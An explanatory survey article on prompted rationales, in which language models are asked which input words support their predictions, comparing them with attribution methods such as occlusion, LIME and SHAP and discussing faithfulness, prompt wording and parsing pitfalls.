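# Asking a language model which input words its prediction rests on: prompted rationales and how far to trust them

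## What a rationale is and what it is meant to show

In natural language processing, a rationale is a set of words from an input text that supports a model's prediction about that text. If a program labels a film review as positive, the rationale might be "superb" and "gripping". Researchers can compute a rationale from the model's inner workings or from its behaviour on altered texts, build a model that has to select the words before it predicts, or ask the model in plain English which words its prediction rests on. The model's answer to that question is a prompted rationale. It is easy to obtain and to read, but it may have nothing to do with how the model reached its prediction.

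One item from e-SNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs, shows the difficulty. The task is to decide whether the premise "Five children playing soccer chase after a ball" entails the hypothesis "There are ten children playing", contradicts it, or does neither. The correct label is contradiction, and human annotators marked "Five" and "ten" as the words behind it. In *Evaluating Human Alignment and Model Faithfulness of LLM Rationale*, Fayyaz, Yin and colleagues (2024) asked several language models for the important words in the same pair. Llama-3-8B, a small open model from Meta, returned "children" and "playing". GPT-4 Turbo returned "children" and "ten", and Mistral-7B returned "Five children" and "ten children".

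Llama-3-8B's choice is odd because its two words are what the sentences have in common, so they are clearly a poor explanation of why the sentences conflict. They could still be the words that moved the model towards a label, but rereading the sentences can't show whether they were.

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. The text it receives is called the prompt, and here it consists of an instruction and the two sentences. The model continues the prompt one token at a time, and each new token depends on all the tokens before it. The prediction is the label it produces. Fayyaz and colleagues used separate prompts for the label and the rationale. The first asked for exactly one of the three labels. The second gave the sentences with a label already filled in and asked for the words most relevant to the relationship between them. In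 the runs that compared models with human annotators, that label was the correct one, whatever the model would have predicted. Llama-3-8B without extra training labelled only 38% of the e-SNLI test items correctly and answered "entailment" on more than 80% of them, so a rationale such as "children" and "playing" may well support a label that the model would not have given.

Two other kinds of explanation resemble a rationale. A free-text explanation is a sentence the model writes in its own words, such as "the premise has five children and the hypothesis has ten". A chain of thought is a series of intermediate steps that the model writes before its answer. Atakishiyev, Babiker and colleagues (2025), in *Explainability of Large Language Models*, doubt that either reliably reflects the computation behind the answer. They describe free-text explanations as stories that the model produces after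 the fact. In their example of a chain of thought, a subtraction problem about apples, the written steps are correct, but a reader can't tell whether the model did the subtraction or matched a pattern from its training data. A rationale is open to the same doubt, but it has the practical advantage that its words are in the input, so an experimenter can delete them and run the model again.

### From selecting words to asking for them

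The modern line of work starts with Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola (2016), in *Rationalizing Neural Predictions*. Their system had two parts that they trained together. A generator read the whole text and picked some of its words, and an encoder then made the prediction from those words alone. Write z_t = 1 if the generator picks word t and 0 if it does not, x for the text and y for the correct answer. The cost that training pushes down is then

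cost = ‖enc(z, x) − y‖² + λ₁‖z‖ + λ₂ Σ |z_t − z_{t−1}|

The first term is the error of a prediction that uses only the picked words. The second grows with the number of words picked. The third grows with each switch between picked and unpicked words, which favours phrases over scattered words. The constants λ₁ and λ₂ set the weight of brevity and continuity relative to accuracy. Training used no human rationales.

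Lei and colleagues tested it on beer reviews whose writers had rated appearance, smell and other aspects separately. For a five-star appearance rating, the words to find were "a very pleasant ruby red-amber color". On roughly a thousand reviews in which people had labeled each sentence, 96% of the words that the generator picked for appearance were in sentences about appearance. A model that picked words by attention weight reached 81%, and an older word-counting classifier 38%, with all three selecting 13 or 14% of the text. According to the survey *Learning with Latent Structures in Natural Language Processing* (2022), the method was about as accurate as a model given the full text, although in most cases it kept no more than 30% of the words.

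This design guarantees that the unselected words did not directly influence the encoder, which never saw them. But the generator saw the whole input, so in principle it could work out the contradiction between "Five" and "ten" and signal it to the encoder by selecting some unrelated word. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, warn against taking any model's built-in interpretability on trust, and want researchers to test it like any other claim. Chan, Sanjabi and colleagues (2022), in *UNIREX*, note that such pipelines usually predict less well than ordinary models, since they hide part of the input from the predictor and are hard to train. However, Chrysostomou and Aletras (2022), in *An Empirical Study on Explanations in Out-of-Domain Settings*, found comparable accuracy on texts from unfamiliar domains.

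By 2019 many groups were extracting rationales, each on its own data and with its own measures. In *ERASER*, DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019) put seven datasets with human-marked rationales into one format. The average length of an item ranges from 16 tokens in e-SNLI to nearly 5,000 in a dataset of full medical trial reports. The benchmark scores a rationale both for its overlap with the human marks and for its influence on the model, which it measures by removing the rationale or keeping only the rationale. The paper also records the rules that the e-SNLI annotators followed. For a contradiction they had to mark at least one word in each sentence, and for a neutral pair they could mark words only in the hypothesis. So the human answer, "Five" and "ten", depends partly on the instructions as well as on the sentences.

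ChatGPT follows instructions, so after OpenAI released it at the end of 2022, anyone could request a rationale in one sentence. Often they didn't need to ask. Huang, Mamidanna and colleagues (2023) observed in *Can Large Language Models Explain Themselves?* that when ChatGPT was asked only whether a film review was positive, it often also quoted the phrases that supported its answer.

This step removed the guarantee that the prediction rests only on the listed words. In the 2016 design, if the generator left out "soccer", the encoder could not use it. Llama-3-8B had all thirteen words of the example available when it classified, and again when it wrote its list. The list is more generated text, and nothing in the procedure forces it to match what happened during classification.

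### Computing a rationale instead

An attribution method gives each input token a number for its contribution to the prediction, and the tokens with the highest numbers form the rationale. Seven such methods are the usual standard of comparison for prompted rationales. Below, the model's score is the probability it gives to "contradiction".

The simplest method is occlusion, which means deleting a single word, running the model again and recording how far the score falls. Li, Monroe and Jurafsky (2016), in *Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure*, found that the score can also rise. A sentiment model did better on the favourable line "skip work to see it at the first opportunity" when they erased "skip".

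*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, which deletes many random combinations of words from a text and records the model's score for each resulting version. It then fits a simple linear formula to those scores, giving more weight to the versions closest to the original. Each word's coefficient is its importance score.

In *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, Lundberg and Lee (2017) present SHAP, a method based on game theory. It adds the features of an input one at a time, measures how much each addition changes the expected score, and averages these changes over every possible order. Suppose a model's contradiction score is 1 when both "Five" and "ten" are present and 0 otherwise. Occlusion gives each word the full 1, so together they account for twice the score. SHAP gives all the credit to whichever word is added second, so each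 word averages one half over the two orders. If either word were enough by itself, occlusion would give both zero, because the other word would always remain, but SHAP would still give each one half.

Gradient saliency uses calculus to find how quickly the score would change if the numbers representing each token inside the model changed slightly. It does this without deleting any tokens. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (2013) introduced the idea for images, where a single backward pass through the network gives the values for every pixel.

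Input×Gradient multiplies the gradient by the input. *Not Just a Black Box* (2016) explains that the product approximates how the score would change if the input went to zero. The same paper describes a general weakness of gradients, which is that a network unit that is switched off has a gradient of zero even when its being off carries information.

Transformers, the architecture behind current language models, already contain attention weights, which set how much each position takes in from the others. One can read these weights as measures of importance, but DeYoung and colleagues consider them unreliable for this purpose, probably because each position's contents have already mixed with those of its neighbours by the time the weights apply.

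Layer-wise relevance propagation starts from the output score and distributes it backward through the network, layer by layer, until each input token has a share. *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (2017) proves that one common version is equivalent to backpropagation with a modified gradient, so the method is closer to the gradient methods than it looks.

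All of these methods return one number per word. Jacovi and Goldberg observe that such scores rest on the assumption that different parts of the input contribute independently. That assumption fails in the soccer pair, where "five" contradicts nothing until "ten" appears. A prompted list of words has the same limitation.

### Faithfulness and human agreement

Jacovi and Goldberg separate two qualities that earlier papers had often treated as one. Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects the reasoning that produced the model's prediction. Plausibility is how convincing the explanation is to people. Researchers usually measure a rationale's plausibility by its overlap with the words that annotators marked, which is more plainly called human agreement. On the soccer pair, Llama-3-8B scores zero on this measure, while GPT-4 Turbo gets one of the two words right.

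A rationale can agree with human annotators without being faithful, and vice versa. For example, a model might have learned from its training data to label any hypothesis that begins "There are" as a contradiction. Asked for its important words, it returns "Five" and "ten", because a person would write those. The rationale agrees fully with the annotators but isn't faithful at all. Another model might answer "contradiction" whenever both sentences mention children playing, and return "children" and "playing". This rationale agrees with no annotator, but it is entirely faithful and shows that the classifier is broken. A rationale can also be partly faithful. If a model reacts to any number word in the hypothesis, "ten" belongs in its rationale but "Five" has no effect on the prediction. This is one reason to follow Jacovi and Goldberg in treating faithfulness as a matter of degree.

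Some real models resemble the second imaginary model. Ribeiro and colleagues examined a classifier that sorted newsgroup posts into Christianity and atheism with 94% accuracy on unseen posts. LIME showed that it relied on words such as "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which come from message headers. "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class. No annotator would mark that word. A rationale that cited a religious word instead would have looked better but hidden the fault.

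People therefore can't judge faithfulness by reading a rationale. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that anyone who understood the model well enough to do so would not need the explanation. An explanation can also help its users without being faithful. They describe an imaginary system that highlights random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would soon learn when to trust it and would do better at their task, though the highlights reflect nothing about the model's decision. Jacovi and Goldberg worry most about a judge who reads a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, finds the accompanying explanation convincing, and takes it for the model's real reasoning.

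### Why anyone asks the model

Because so little is guaranteed, the appeal of prompting is mostly practical. Gradients, attention weights and relevance propagation all require access to the model's internals, which the companies behind the best-known models don't give. Huang and colleagues could not compute any gradient method for ChatGPT, so they compared its answers with occlusion and LIME instead. These methods need only the model's outputs, but they need many. Occlusion takes one run per word plus the original, which makes fourteen runs for the soccer pair. Ribeiro and colleagues used 5,000 altered samples when they timed LIME. An exact SHAP calculation over thirteen words would have to cover 8,192 combinations, so people approximate it.

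A prompted rationale takes one query and no special software, and it consists of words that a lay reader can understand. Early measurements of its faithfulness conflict. Huang and colleagues found it about as faithful as occlusion and LIME, while Fayyaz and colleagues found it less faithful than gradient methods. It is clearly easier to obtain than the explanations those methods produce. Huang and colleagues had ChatGPT return the label and the important words in the same reply, so the explanation needed no separate query.

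## Wording the request and reading the answer

Researchers have asked models for different kinds of rationale, in wordings that can look interchangeable. Fayyaz and colleagues asked for the words "most relevant to understanding the relationship" between the two e-SNLI sentences. Randl, Pavlopoulos and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Reliability of Self-Explanations in Large Language Models*, had the model classify a text and then asked, "What is the most important phrase influencing your assessment?" Madsen, Chandar and Reddy (2024), in *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?*, asked for the most important words in a film review, "such that without these words the sentiment can not be determined".

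The relevance question is about the text. Someone who knew nothing about the model could answer it for the soccer pair by comparing the sentences, and would probably pick "Five" and "ten". That would be a good answer even if neither word affected Llama-3-8B's label. The influence question is about the assessment the model has just made, so the same person could only guess. The model may be guessing too, and the wording of the question can't prevent that.

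The necessity question is harder to satisfy, because the text left after removing the listed words must leave the sentiment open. One review that Madsen and colleagues used calls a film about Ned Kelly awful, complains that it seems to be set in America and that its Australian hero has an Irish accent, and calls it the worst film the writer has seen in a long time. Llama-2-70B listed "Awful" and "Worst". That is a good answer about relevance but a wrong one about necessity, because the complaints about setting and accent remain, and the model still labelled the review negative after the researchers hid both words.

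Other studies used variants of these questions. Brandl and Eberle (2024), in *Comparing zero-shot self-explanations with human rationales in text classification*, asked for words "that show evidence for" a class. Wang and Atanasova (2025), in *Self-Critique and Refinement for Faithful Natural Language Explanations*, had the model rank the input words by their importance "in helping you make your choice". The prompt in *Can LLMs Explain Themselves Counterfactually?* (2025) asked the model for the words, phrases or sentences "that led you to answer" as it did.

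| Study | Core of the request | Subject of the question | Label the model sees | Length of the list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fayyaz and colleagues | "most relevant to understanding the relationship" | the text | a label in the prompt, true or predicted | open, or k copied from annotators |
| Brandl and Eberle | "show evidence for" the class | the text | its own answer, if correct | capped at the annotators' number for reviews, open for news |
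| Randl and colleagues | "influencing your assessment" | the decision | its own answer, in the same chat | as many phrases as annotators marked |
| Wang and Atanasova | "helping you make your choice" | the decision | its own answer, restated in a new prompt | all words ranked, top five kept |
| *Can LLMs Explain Themselves Counterfactually?* | "led you to answer" | the decision | its own answer, restated | open |
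| Madsen and colleagues | "without these words the sentiment can not be determined" | necessity | none | open |

The wording can vary even within a study. For short biographies of medical staff, Fayyaz and colleagues asked which words indicate why the text describes the person as, for example, a surgeon. This is closer to asking for the reasons behind a label, but it still doesn't mention the model. None of the six studies asked the same model the relevance, influence and necessity questions about the same texts, so when their results differ, it is hard to tell how much the wording contributed.

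### Whose reasons, and for which label

Madsen and colleagues asked for the words without which the sentiment can't be determined. One version of the request said "you" can't determine it, another said "a human" can't, and the third named nobody in particular. They thought "you" might matter if a model can predict its own behaviour. For the Ned Kelly review, all three versions produced the same two words, and across their tests with Llama-2-70B the choice made little difference. This isn't very surprising, because the word "you" gives the model no new information about how it reached its label, and the model can still answer as any reader would.

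The studies also differ in what the model's context contains when it explains its label. Randl and colleagues kept the text, the model's label and the request in a single chat. The models they tested process text from left to right, so a later question does not change their internal representations of the earlier text. What the model computed while producing its label is therefore still available when it explains, although it may not use it. Wang and Atanasova instead opened a new prompt, repeated the text and told the model which answer it had selected. The model can't verify this, and the prompt could equally name an answer it never chose. Fayyaz and colleagues wrote the label under the text without attributing it to anyone. Madsen and colleagues gave no label in the session that produced the word list, so the model has to work out the sentiment again and might reach a different answer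 from the one it gave in the previous session.

If the prompt supplies a label, it can be either the true label or the one the model predicted. Fayyaz and colleagues supplied the true label only when they compared models with annotators, who had marked reasons for that label. To test faithfulness they used the predicted label, because faithfulness concerns the prediction the model made. The two labels differ whenever the model is wrong, as Llama-3-8B was on most of the e-SNLI items. In those cases, words that justify the true label can't explain the model's decision.

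Brandl and Eberle avoided the problem by keeping only the texts that the model had classified correctly, as did Madsen and colleagues. This removes few film reviews, since all four of Brandl and Eberle's models were right on at least 84% of them in English, Danish and Italian. It removes more texts from their second dataset, RaFoLa, which consists of news articles that annotators searched for signs of forced labour, because accuracy there was as low as 39% for one model on one of the signs. The discarded texts are also the model's mistakes, which are often the predictions that a user most wants explained.

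### How many words

An open request doesn't specify how important a word must be to make the list, so the model's threshold can be far from a person's. In their first trials with short film reviews, Brandl and Eberle found that without precise instructions the model returned about 80% of the tokens, while annotators had marked about 30%. For a review of average length (18 tokens), that is roughly 14 tokens against 5.

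A list that long is of little use to a reader, and it also distorts the usual measurements. Researchers often score overlap with annotators by F1, which combines precision (the share of the model's words that the annotators also marked) and recall (the share of the annotators' words that the model found). Suppose the annotators marked 30% of a text. A random list of the same length would have a precision and a recall of about 0.3 each, and so an F1 of 0.3. A random list covering 80% of the text would have the same precision but a recall of 0.8, which gives

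F1 = 2 × 0.3 × 0.8 / (0.3 + 0.8) ≈ 0.44

The longer list scores better even though it contains no insight. It also scores better on tests that delete the listed words, because many classifiers would change their answer if four fifths of a review were removed.

Researchers fix how many words the model should pick, usually by copying the number from the human annotation. Fayyaz and colleagues tried both an open request and a top-k request, where k was the number of words annotators had marked in that item. The top-k request let them hide the same number of words for every method they compared, and it raised agreement with the annotators. Brandl and Eberle asked for "a maximum of x individual words", also taking x from the annotation. On the first of their two sets of English reviews, where annotators had marked 29% of the tokens, Llama-3.1-8B returned 25%, Mistral-7B 32% and Mixtral-8x7B 14%.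 Across all the reviews, Mistral-7B exceeded its limit in about a third of its replies.

They set no limit for the news articles because they judged the problem to be less pronounced there, but that is true only for some models. On articles about the abuse of vulnerable workers, annotators marked 5% of the tokens. Llama-2-13B also returned 5%, but Llama-3.1-8B returned 23%, which is 4.6 times the annotators' share and a larger multiple than 80% against 30%. Since the excess depends on the model and the text, no single correction factor would remove it.

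Copying k from the annotators makes comparisons between methods fair, but it gives the model part of the human answer. In the soccer pair, a request for two words already rules out a four-word list such as "Five", "ten", "children" and "playing". Ordinary users can't reproduce this setup, because a person who wants to know why a model rejected a complaint or flagged a message has no annotations to count. They also can't reliably estimate k from the length of the text, since annotators marked about 30% of a short review but only 4 to 7% of a news article.

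One alternative is to fix the number of words. Wang and Atanasova kept the top five for every input. They had tried lists of up to nine and found that most of the benefit came with the first five, which also carried 70 to 80% of the total importance according to attribution methods. But they were using the words as feedback to help the model improve a free-text explanation, and five may not suit other purposes. Five words are 38% of the soccer pair and about 0.1% of a 5,000-word trial report. Another alternative is the necessity question, which tells the model to add words until the rest of the text no longer settles the answer. This needs no annotator, but the model must be able to tell when to stop, and Llama-2-70B stopped too early on the Ned Kelly review.

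The number is also hard to interpret unless it is clear whether it counts words or phrases. Randl and colleagues asked for as many phrases as the annotators had marked. For a review that begins "Hints are made to the audience that this film could be a blast", Llama-3-8B returned one phrase, "Alas, these are only hints", which makes up five of the review's eighteen words. Mistral-7B's answer for the soccer pair, "Five children" and "ten children", could likewise be counted as two phrases or four words. Phrases are easier to read than scattered words, but they include neighbouring words that may have had no influence on the label.

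### How far the wording changes the answer

Much of the recent evidence on this comes from neighbouring tasks. In *LLMs as Span Annotators*, Kasner, Zouhar and colleagues (2025) had models find errors in short machine-written texts and quote each faulty passage. In a trial on 84 texts, Llama 3.3 70B marked 2.4 passages per text when the prompt contained the full guidelines for annotators, and 3.4 without the detailed guidelines. When the prompt added a request for step-by-step reasoning to the full guidelines, it marked only 0.8, because it tended to identify errors and then dismiss them as it reasoned. DeepSeek-R1 70B, which reasons before answering whether or not it is asked to, stayed between 1.0 and 1.6 under every prompt. An instruction that doesn't mention how many passages to mark can thus cut the number marked to a third, at least for some models.

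*When Stability Fails* (2026) reports a similar effect in biology. Models received identical data on gene activity and had to return a ranked list of 20 genes. Two prompts with nearly the same meaning produced almost the same list from some models and almost entirely different lists from others, even where each prompt gave very stable results on repetition. The size of the effect may differ when models choose words in a review, since that is a different task, but the warning about repetition probably still applies. If a model names the same three words five times in a row, it is answering one wording consistently, but it might name other words if the wording changed slightly.

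*An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) tested whether models could edit a text to change their own prediction. When the prompt had them use a rationale as a guide, their edits were smaller and closer to the evidence people had marked, but less faithful, meaning they changed the prediction less reliably. The paper suggests that such rationales may reflect the structure of the prompt more than the model's decision.

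Madsen and colleagues found only small differences between their prompts, but this is weak evidence that wording matters little. All their versions kept the necessity condition, and replacing "you" with "a human" is a much smaller change than asking about influence instead of relevance. They also counted how many lists passed a faithfulness test, and two wordings can have the same pass rate but produce different lists. They consider even one wording that yields unfaithful answers a serious problem, since users will phrase the question however they like. Fayyaz and colleagues point out that attribution methods don't have this weakness because they don't ask for an explanation. The results of these methods can still depend on how the classification prompt is worded.

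### From the reply to a token mask

Testing a rationale requires knowing which positions in the text it covers. The model replies with a string of characters, which a program must convert into positions, and each step of the conversion can introduce errors.

The program that reads the reply first has to find where one item ends and the next begins. Fayyaz and colleagues asked for words separated by vertical bars and no other text. Some replies used commas instead, so the researchers adapted their parser to each model, which they could do because each model's format was fairly consistent. Splitting on commas works for single words, but it would cut the phrase "Alas, these are only hints" into two items. Brandl and Eberle asked for JSON, a standard format for structured data, and had Llama-3 repair replies with syntax errors. Llama-2-13B made such errors in 86% of its replies and Llama-3.1-8B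 in 2%, so most of Llama-2's lists passed through a second model that could in principle have changed a word.

Models also add unrequested text. For the Ned Kelly review, Llama-2-70B introduced its two words with "Sure!" and a sentence announcing the list, despite an instruction not to explain. That sentence contains "the", which also occurs in the review, so a parser that doesn't skip the sentence would count "the" as part of the rationale. Madsen and colleagues extracted the words with simple rules and checked every extraction by hand.

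Some of the words a model lists do not occur in the input. *Strategies for Span Labeling with Large Language Models* (Semin, Dušek and Kasner, 2026) lists ways in which models "fix" text as they copy it, such as correcting typos and changing capital letters. The Ned Kelly review has a misprint, "Ned aKelly", which Llama-2-70B changed to "Ned Kelly" when it rewrote the review. If a rationale contained the corrected name, an exact search for it would find nothing. Approximate matching helps, but it can pick the wrong word. Unmatched words also affect comparisons between methods. Fayyaz and colleagues let each method hide at most k words. An attribution method always picks k words that exist, while a prompted list loses every word that has no match. Fayyaz and colleagues name wrong counts and invented words as one reason why prompted rationales did worse on faithfulness, so part of that gap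 may be due to poor copying.

Repeated words are harder to match to a place in the input. Llama-3-8B's answer for the soccer pair was "children" and "playing", and both words occur once in each sentence. Randl and colleagues map an item to its first occurrence, so masking these words would change only the premise and leave the hypothesis, "There are ten children playing", intact. Masking every occurrence would change both sentences and could well affect the prediction differently. Wang and Atanasova tell the model to list each word once and judge it by its total contribution across all occurrences. This makes the answer unambiguous, but the model can't indicate that only the second "children" mattered.

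The Ned Kelly reply can serve to show the whole conversion. The program drops the opening sentence and the bullet mark, which leaves "Awful" and "Worst". It converts both to lower case and searches the review, where each occurs once, "awful" with a full stop attached that the program has to ignore. It then looks up which tokens cover those characters. Suppose the tokenizer, the component that cuts text into tokens, splits "awful" into "aw" and "ful" and keeps "worst" whole. Around the two words, the mask is then:

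| Token | this | movie | is | aw | ful | . | … | it | is | the | worst | film |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mask | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | … | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

To test the rationale, the program replaces the words marked 1 with a placeholder and runs the classifier again. To compare the rationale with an attribution method, Randl and colleagues replace the zeros of the unmarked tokens with a tiny number, then divide each value by the sum of all values. Each of the three marked tokens here would get about one third, so "awful" would get twice the weight of "worst" only because the tokenizer split it in two.

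Better output formats can prevent some of these errors. Semin and colleagues compared three ways for a model to point at part of its input, using four models with 8 to 70 billion parameters. The model can quote the passage, give its start and end positions, or copy out the whole text with tags around the passage. Their tasks were finding names, grammatical errors, translation errors and artificial word patterns, so they did not test rationales, but the mechanical problem is the same. Tagging gave the most consistent results, but the model has to reproduce the full text each time. Positions worked badly because models are poor at counting characters. Writing position numbers into the input improved results on names by 24 to 52 percentage points, but the method still trailed the others. Quoting was competitive and needed less output than tagging. When the model also stated which occurrence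 it meant, quoting improved by roughly 30 to 50 points on the artificial patterns, where the same words recur often.

Tagging also works for rationales. *Extractive Fact Decomposition for Interpretable Natural Language Inference in one Forward Pass* (2025) describes prompting Qwen2.5-32B to copy a premise and highlight the passages that support a given statement, much as the e-SNLI annotators did. If the copy is accurate, the highlights show which occurrence of a repeated word belongs to the rationale.

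Many systems can now force a model's output to be valid JSON, which would have prevented most of Llama-2's syntax errors. Valid JSON can still contain quotations that don't occur in the input, and Semin and colleagues found that forcing it sometimes lowered accuracy because it stopped models from reasoning briefly before they answered. Their method, LogitMatch, restricts the quotation instead. The model must start quoting with a token that occurs in the input, and after that it can only continue with the text that follows or close the quotation. The rule has to allow for different ways of splitting a word into tokens, since a model may write "Hello" as "Hel" and "lo" even if the input contained it as one token. With LogitMatch, Llama 3.3 70B kept the spaces in "Saint - Gaudens", which it had otherwise removed.

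## Asking before or after the prediction, for a short list or for scores

When a reply contains both a label and a rationale, putting the rationale first is called explain-then-predict, and putting the label first is called predict-then-explain. The names go back to the 2018 paper that introduced e-SNLI. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still uses them and adds a third category for systems that produce the label and explanation jointly. A model that writes one token at a time can't do this, so even when asked for both together, it has to write one before the other.

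### What each order allows

Suppose ChatGPT has to label the sentence "Offers that rare combination of entertainment and education" as positive (1) or negative (0) and name its two most important words. If the list comes first, the model writes "entertainment, education", and these words become part of the text it reads when it picks the label, so a different list could have led to a different label. If the label comes first, the model writes "1" after reading only the instruction and the sentence, then writes the list with the "1" in view. The list can't have caused the label, because it didn't exist yet, but the label can shape the list. After a "0", the model would have had to look for words that make the sentence negative.

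Write x for the instruction and the sentence, r for the rationale and y for the label. With the rationale first, the model draws r from P(r | x) and then y from P(y | x, r). With the label first, it draws y from P(y | x) and then r from P(r | x, y). Within a single probability distribution the order would make no difference, because

P(r | x) · P(y | x, r) = P(y | x) · P(r | x, y)

The instruction has to specify whether the prediction or the explanation comes first, so the prompt x differs between the two cases, and the model's two output distributions need not match.

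Siegel, Heess and colleagues (2025) distinguish two kinds of faithfulness in *Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale*. An explanation is causally faithful if the prediction depends on its text, which is possible only if the explanation comes before the answer. It has explanatory faithfulness if it describes the decision correctly, which an explanation written after the answer can also do. Putting the explanation first doesn't guarantee causal faithfulness, because the model still sees the whole input and can ignore its own list.

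### ChatGPT on a hundred film-review sentences

In 2023, Huang and colleagues compared the two orders in a study that most later work on prompted rationales builds on. They tested ChatGPT, set to always pick the most probable token, on 100 random test sentences from the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, a collection of film-review sentences that people had rated from 0 (negative) to 1 (positive). They split the ratings at 0.5 to get two labels. They used only 100 sentences because the full set of experiments took about half an hour per sentence.

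In each order, Huang and colleagues asked for either a score for every word and punctuation mark or a top-k list without scores. The scores ran from −1 for negative to 1 for positive, with three decimal places. ChatGPT followed the score format only when the prompt asked for a list in Python syntax. The researchers worried that this unnatural format might make the scores less faithful, which was partly why they added the top-k prompts. All four prompts also asked for a label and the model's confidence in it, between 0 and 1.

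The paper gives the rule for k as min(1, ⌊L/5⌋), where L is the number of words and the brackets mean rounding down. This can't be the rule used, because it never gives more than 1 and the printed example asks for three words from a sentence of 17 words and two punctuation marks. The intended rule is probably max(1, ⌊L/5⌋), which gives 3 for that sentence and at least 1 for a very short one.

ChatGPT labelled 92% of the sentences correctly when it gave no explanation. When it also gave scores, it got 88% right with the label first and 85% with the explanation first. With top-k lists, the figures were 83% and 80%. Each percentage point represents one sentence, so the three-point gap between the orders could easily be chance, but the fall from 92% to 80% is harder to attribute to chance.

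Huang and colleagues suspect that a score for each word can't represent the reasoning that sentiment requires, and that a model that has to write the scores first therefore has a poor basis for its label. In one example that fits this view, the sentence begins "It 's never a good sign" and complains that the star spends the whole film in a coma. When asked to explain first, ChatGPT gave "good" 0.8 and "sign" 0.6, but "never" −0.5 and "coma" −0.7. The scores for all the words add up to +2.3, yet ChatGPT then correctly labeled the sentence negative, with a confidence of 0.7. It clearly didn't reach that label by adding up the scores.

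### No winner on faithfulness

Huang and colleagues compared ChatGPT's scores for the input words with those from occlusion and LIME on several measures. Comprehensiveness is the fall in the model's confidence in its prediction when the rationale is removed, and sufficiency is the fall when only the rationale is kept. Since OpenAI gave no access to token probabilities, they used the confidence that ChatGPT wrote in its reply.

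| Order | Method | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Labels flipped by removing the top word (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label first | Occlusion | 0.20 | 0.23 | 14% |
| Label first | LIME | 0.27 | 0.20 | 10% |
| Label first | ChatGPT's scores | 0.27 | 0.22 | 7% |
| Explanation first | Occlusion | 0.15 | 0.26 | 18% |
| Explanation first | LIME | 0.17 | 0.22 | 13% |
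| Explanation first | ChatGPT's scores | 0.19 | 0.25 | 16% |

No method was best on every measure. Occlusion did best on the flips, but that measure favours it by design, because occlusion ranks words by what happens when one is removed. The top-k lists were no better overall. They had the best sufficiency in both orders, though only by 0.01 over LIME, and their comprehensiveness was 0.10 and 0.11, compared with 0.17 and 0.18 for LIME.

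Every pair of methods also disagreed strongly about which words mattered. For older classifiers, methods that disagree usually also differ in how well they do on faithfulness tests, but here they scored about the same. Huang and colleagues suggest that either the tests could not separate good explanations from bad ones, or a much better explanation exists and none of the methods found it. Their data favour the first possibility. Removing a single word left ChatGPT's stated confidence exactly unchanged for 54.5% of words with the label first and for 82.6% with the explanation first, and a test that works by removing words can measure little if the confidence hardly changes. Randl and colleagues add that 100 sentences may have been too few.

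The higher figure for the explanation-first prompt is consistent with what Siegel and colleagues later observed. Across the 75 models they tested, predictions tended to be more confident when the model gave its explanation first, because the label then depends on an explanation that already suggests it. Small changes to the input therefore produced fewer intermediate shifts in probability. Deleting words to test an explanation-first rationale may have little effect for this reason alone.

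Running time also limited the comparison. Huang and colleagues cut LIME from its usual 5,000 altered versions of a text to ten per token, an average of 183 queries, and it still took about 20 minutes per sentence. ChatGPT therefore matched a much reduced LIME, and the full version might have done better.

### What went wrong with the scores

ChatGPT's scores had far less detail than three decimal places suggest. The sentences averaged 18.2 words, but a reply contained on average only 2.72 different values when the explanation came first and 5.69 when the label came first. Most were round numbers such as 0.5 and 0.75. With fewer than three values for eighteen words, most words are tied. The faithfulness tests had to break these ties at random to decide which word to remove next, so their results partly reflected the random choices.

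The meaning of the numbers also shifted. In a sentence praising a "wonderful portrait of a conflicted soldier", the word "conflicted" got −0.5 with the explanation first and 0.8 with the label first. In the label-first reply, the model had already labeled the sentence positive, so it may have been fitting the word's score to that label. It may also have stopped using the sign for sentiment and scored importance alone. In another label-first reply, the model labeled a sentence about Japanese animation negative but gave no word a score below zero, which supports the second reading.

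The scores don't always match the short lists either. For the sentence in the top-k example, which begins "A film that takes you inside the rhythms of its subject", ChatGPT listed "rhythms", "experience" and "watch" in both orders. When it had to score the words of the same sentence under the label-first prompt, it gave "watch" only 0.4, below "inside" at 0.6 and "film" and "subject" at 0.5. It also left out one of the three occurrences of "you", although the instructions were to score every word.

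Huang and colleagues tried to get finer scores by putting worked examples with values such as 0.825 and −0.602 in the prompt. The scores became less round, but ChatGPT copied many of them from the examples. In one output shown in the paper, the model gave 15 of the 25 items in the new sentence, including "absolute" and "top", the 0.033 that a worked example had given "the". It also gave "great" the same 0.825 as in the prompt. The researchers considered this a basic flaw because the numbers came from a person's idea of importance, not from the model's treatment of the sentence. They ran the main experiments without examples. Randl and colleagues object to asking for numbers at all, since language models were not designed to give each token a numerical importance score.

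A short list avoids false precision, but it can't show that one word mattered twice as much as another, or that a word counted against the label. If ChatGPT really distinguishes only three levels of importance, though, a list of the top few words loses little information.

### A new prompt makes a different model

When ChatGPT gave its label before its explanation, its accuracy was four points below the 92% it reached without explaining. The explanation came after the label, so it can't have caused the drop. If the drop is real, the longer instruction caused it, because the model read the request for scores before choosing the label.

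Huang and colleagues conclude from this kind of effect that the same weights with a different prompt are in effect a different model, because a model's output depends on both its context and its weights, the numbers fixed by training. They therefore did not treat explanations from the two orders as competing accounts of one decision. They also had to run occlusion and LIME with the matching prompt. To find the occlusion score of "like" in "I really like this movie", they sent ChatGPT the sentence with and without the word, each time with the full request for scores, and discarded the word scores ChatGPT returned.

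The top-k lists did not fit this scheme, because a model needs a different instruction to write one. Huang and colleagues treated such a list as an outside explainer's account of the model that gives scores. But they report the top-k comparison under accuracies of 80% and 83%, which belong to the top-k prompts, so it isn't clear which model's predictions those tests used.

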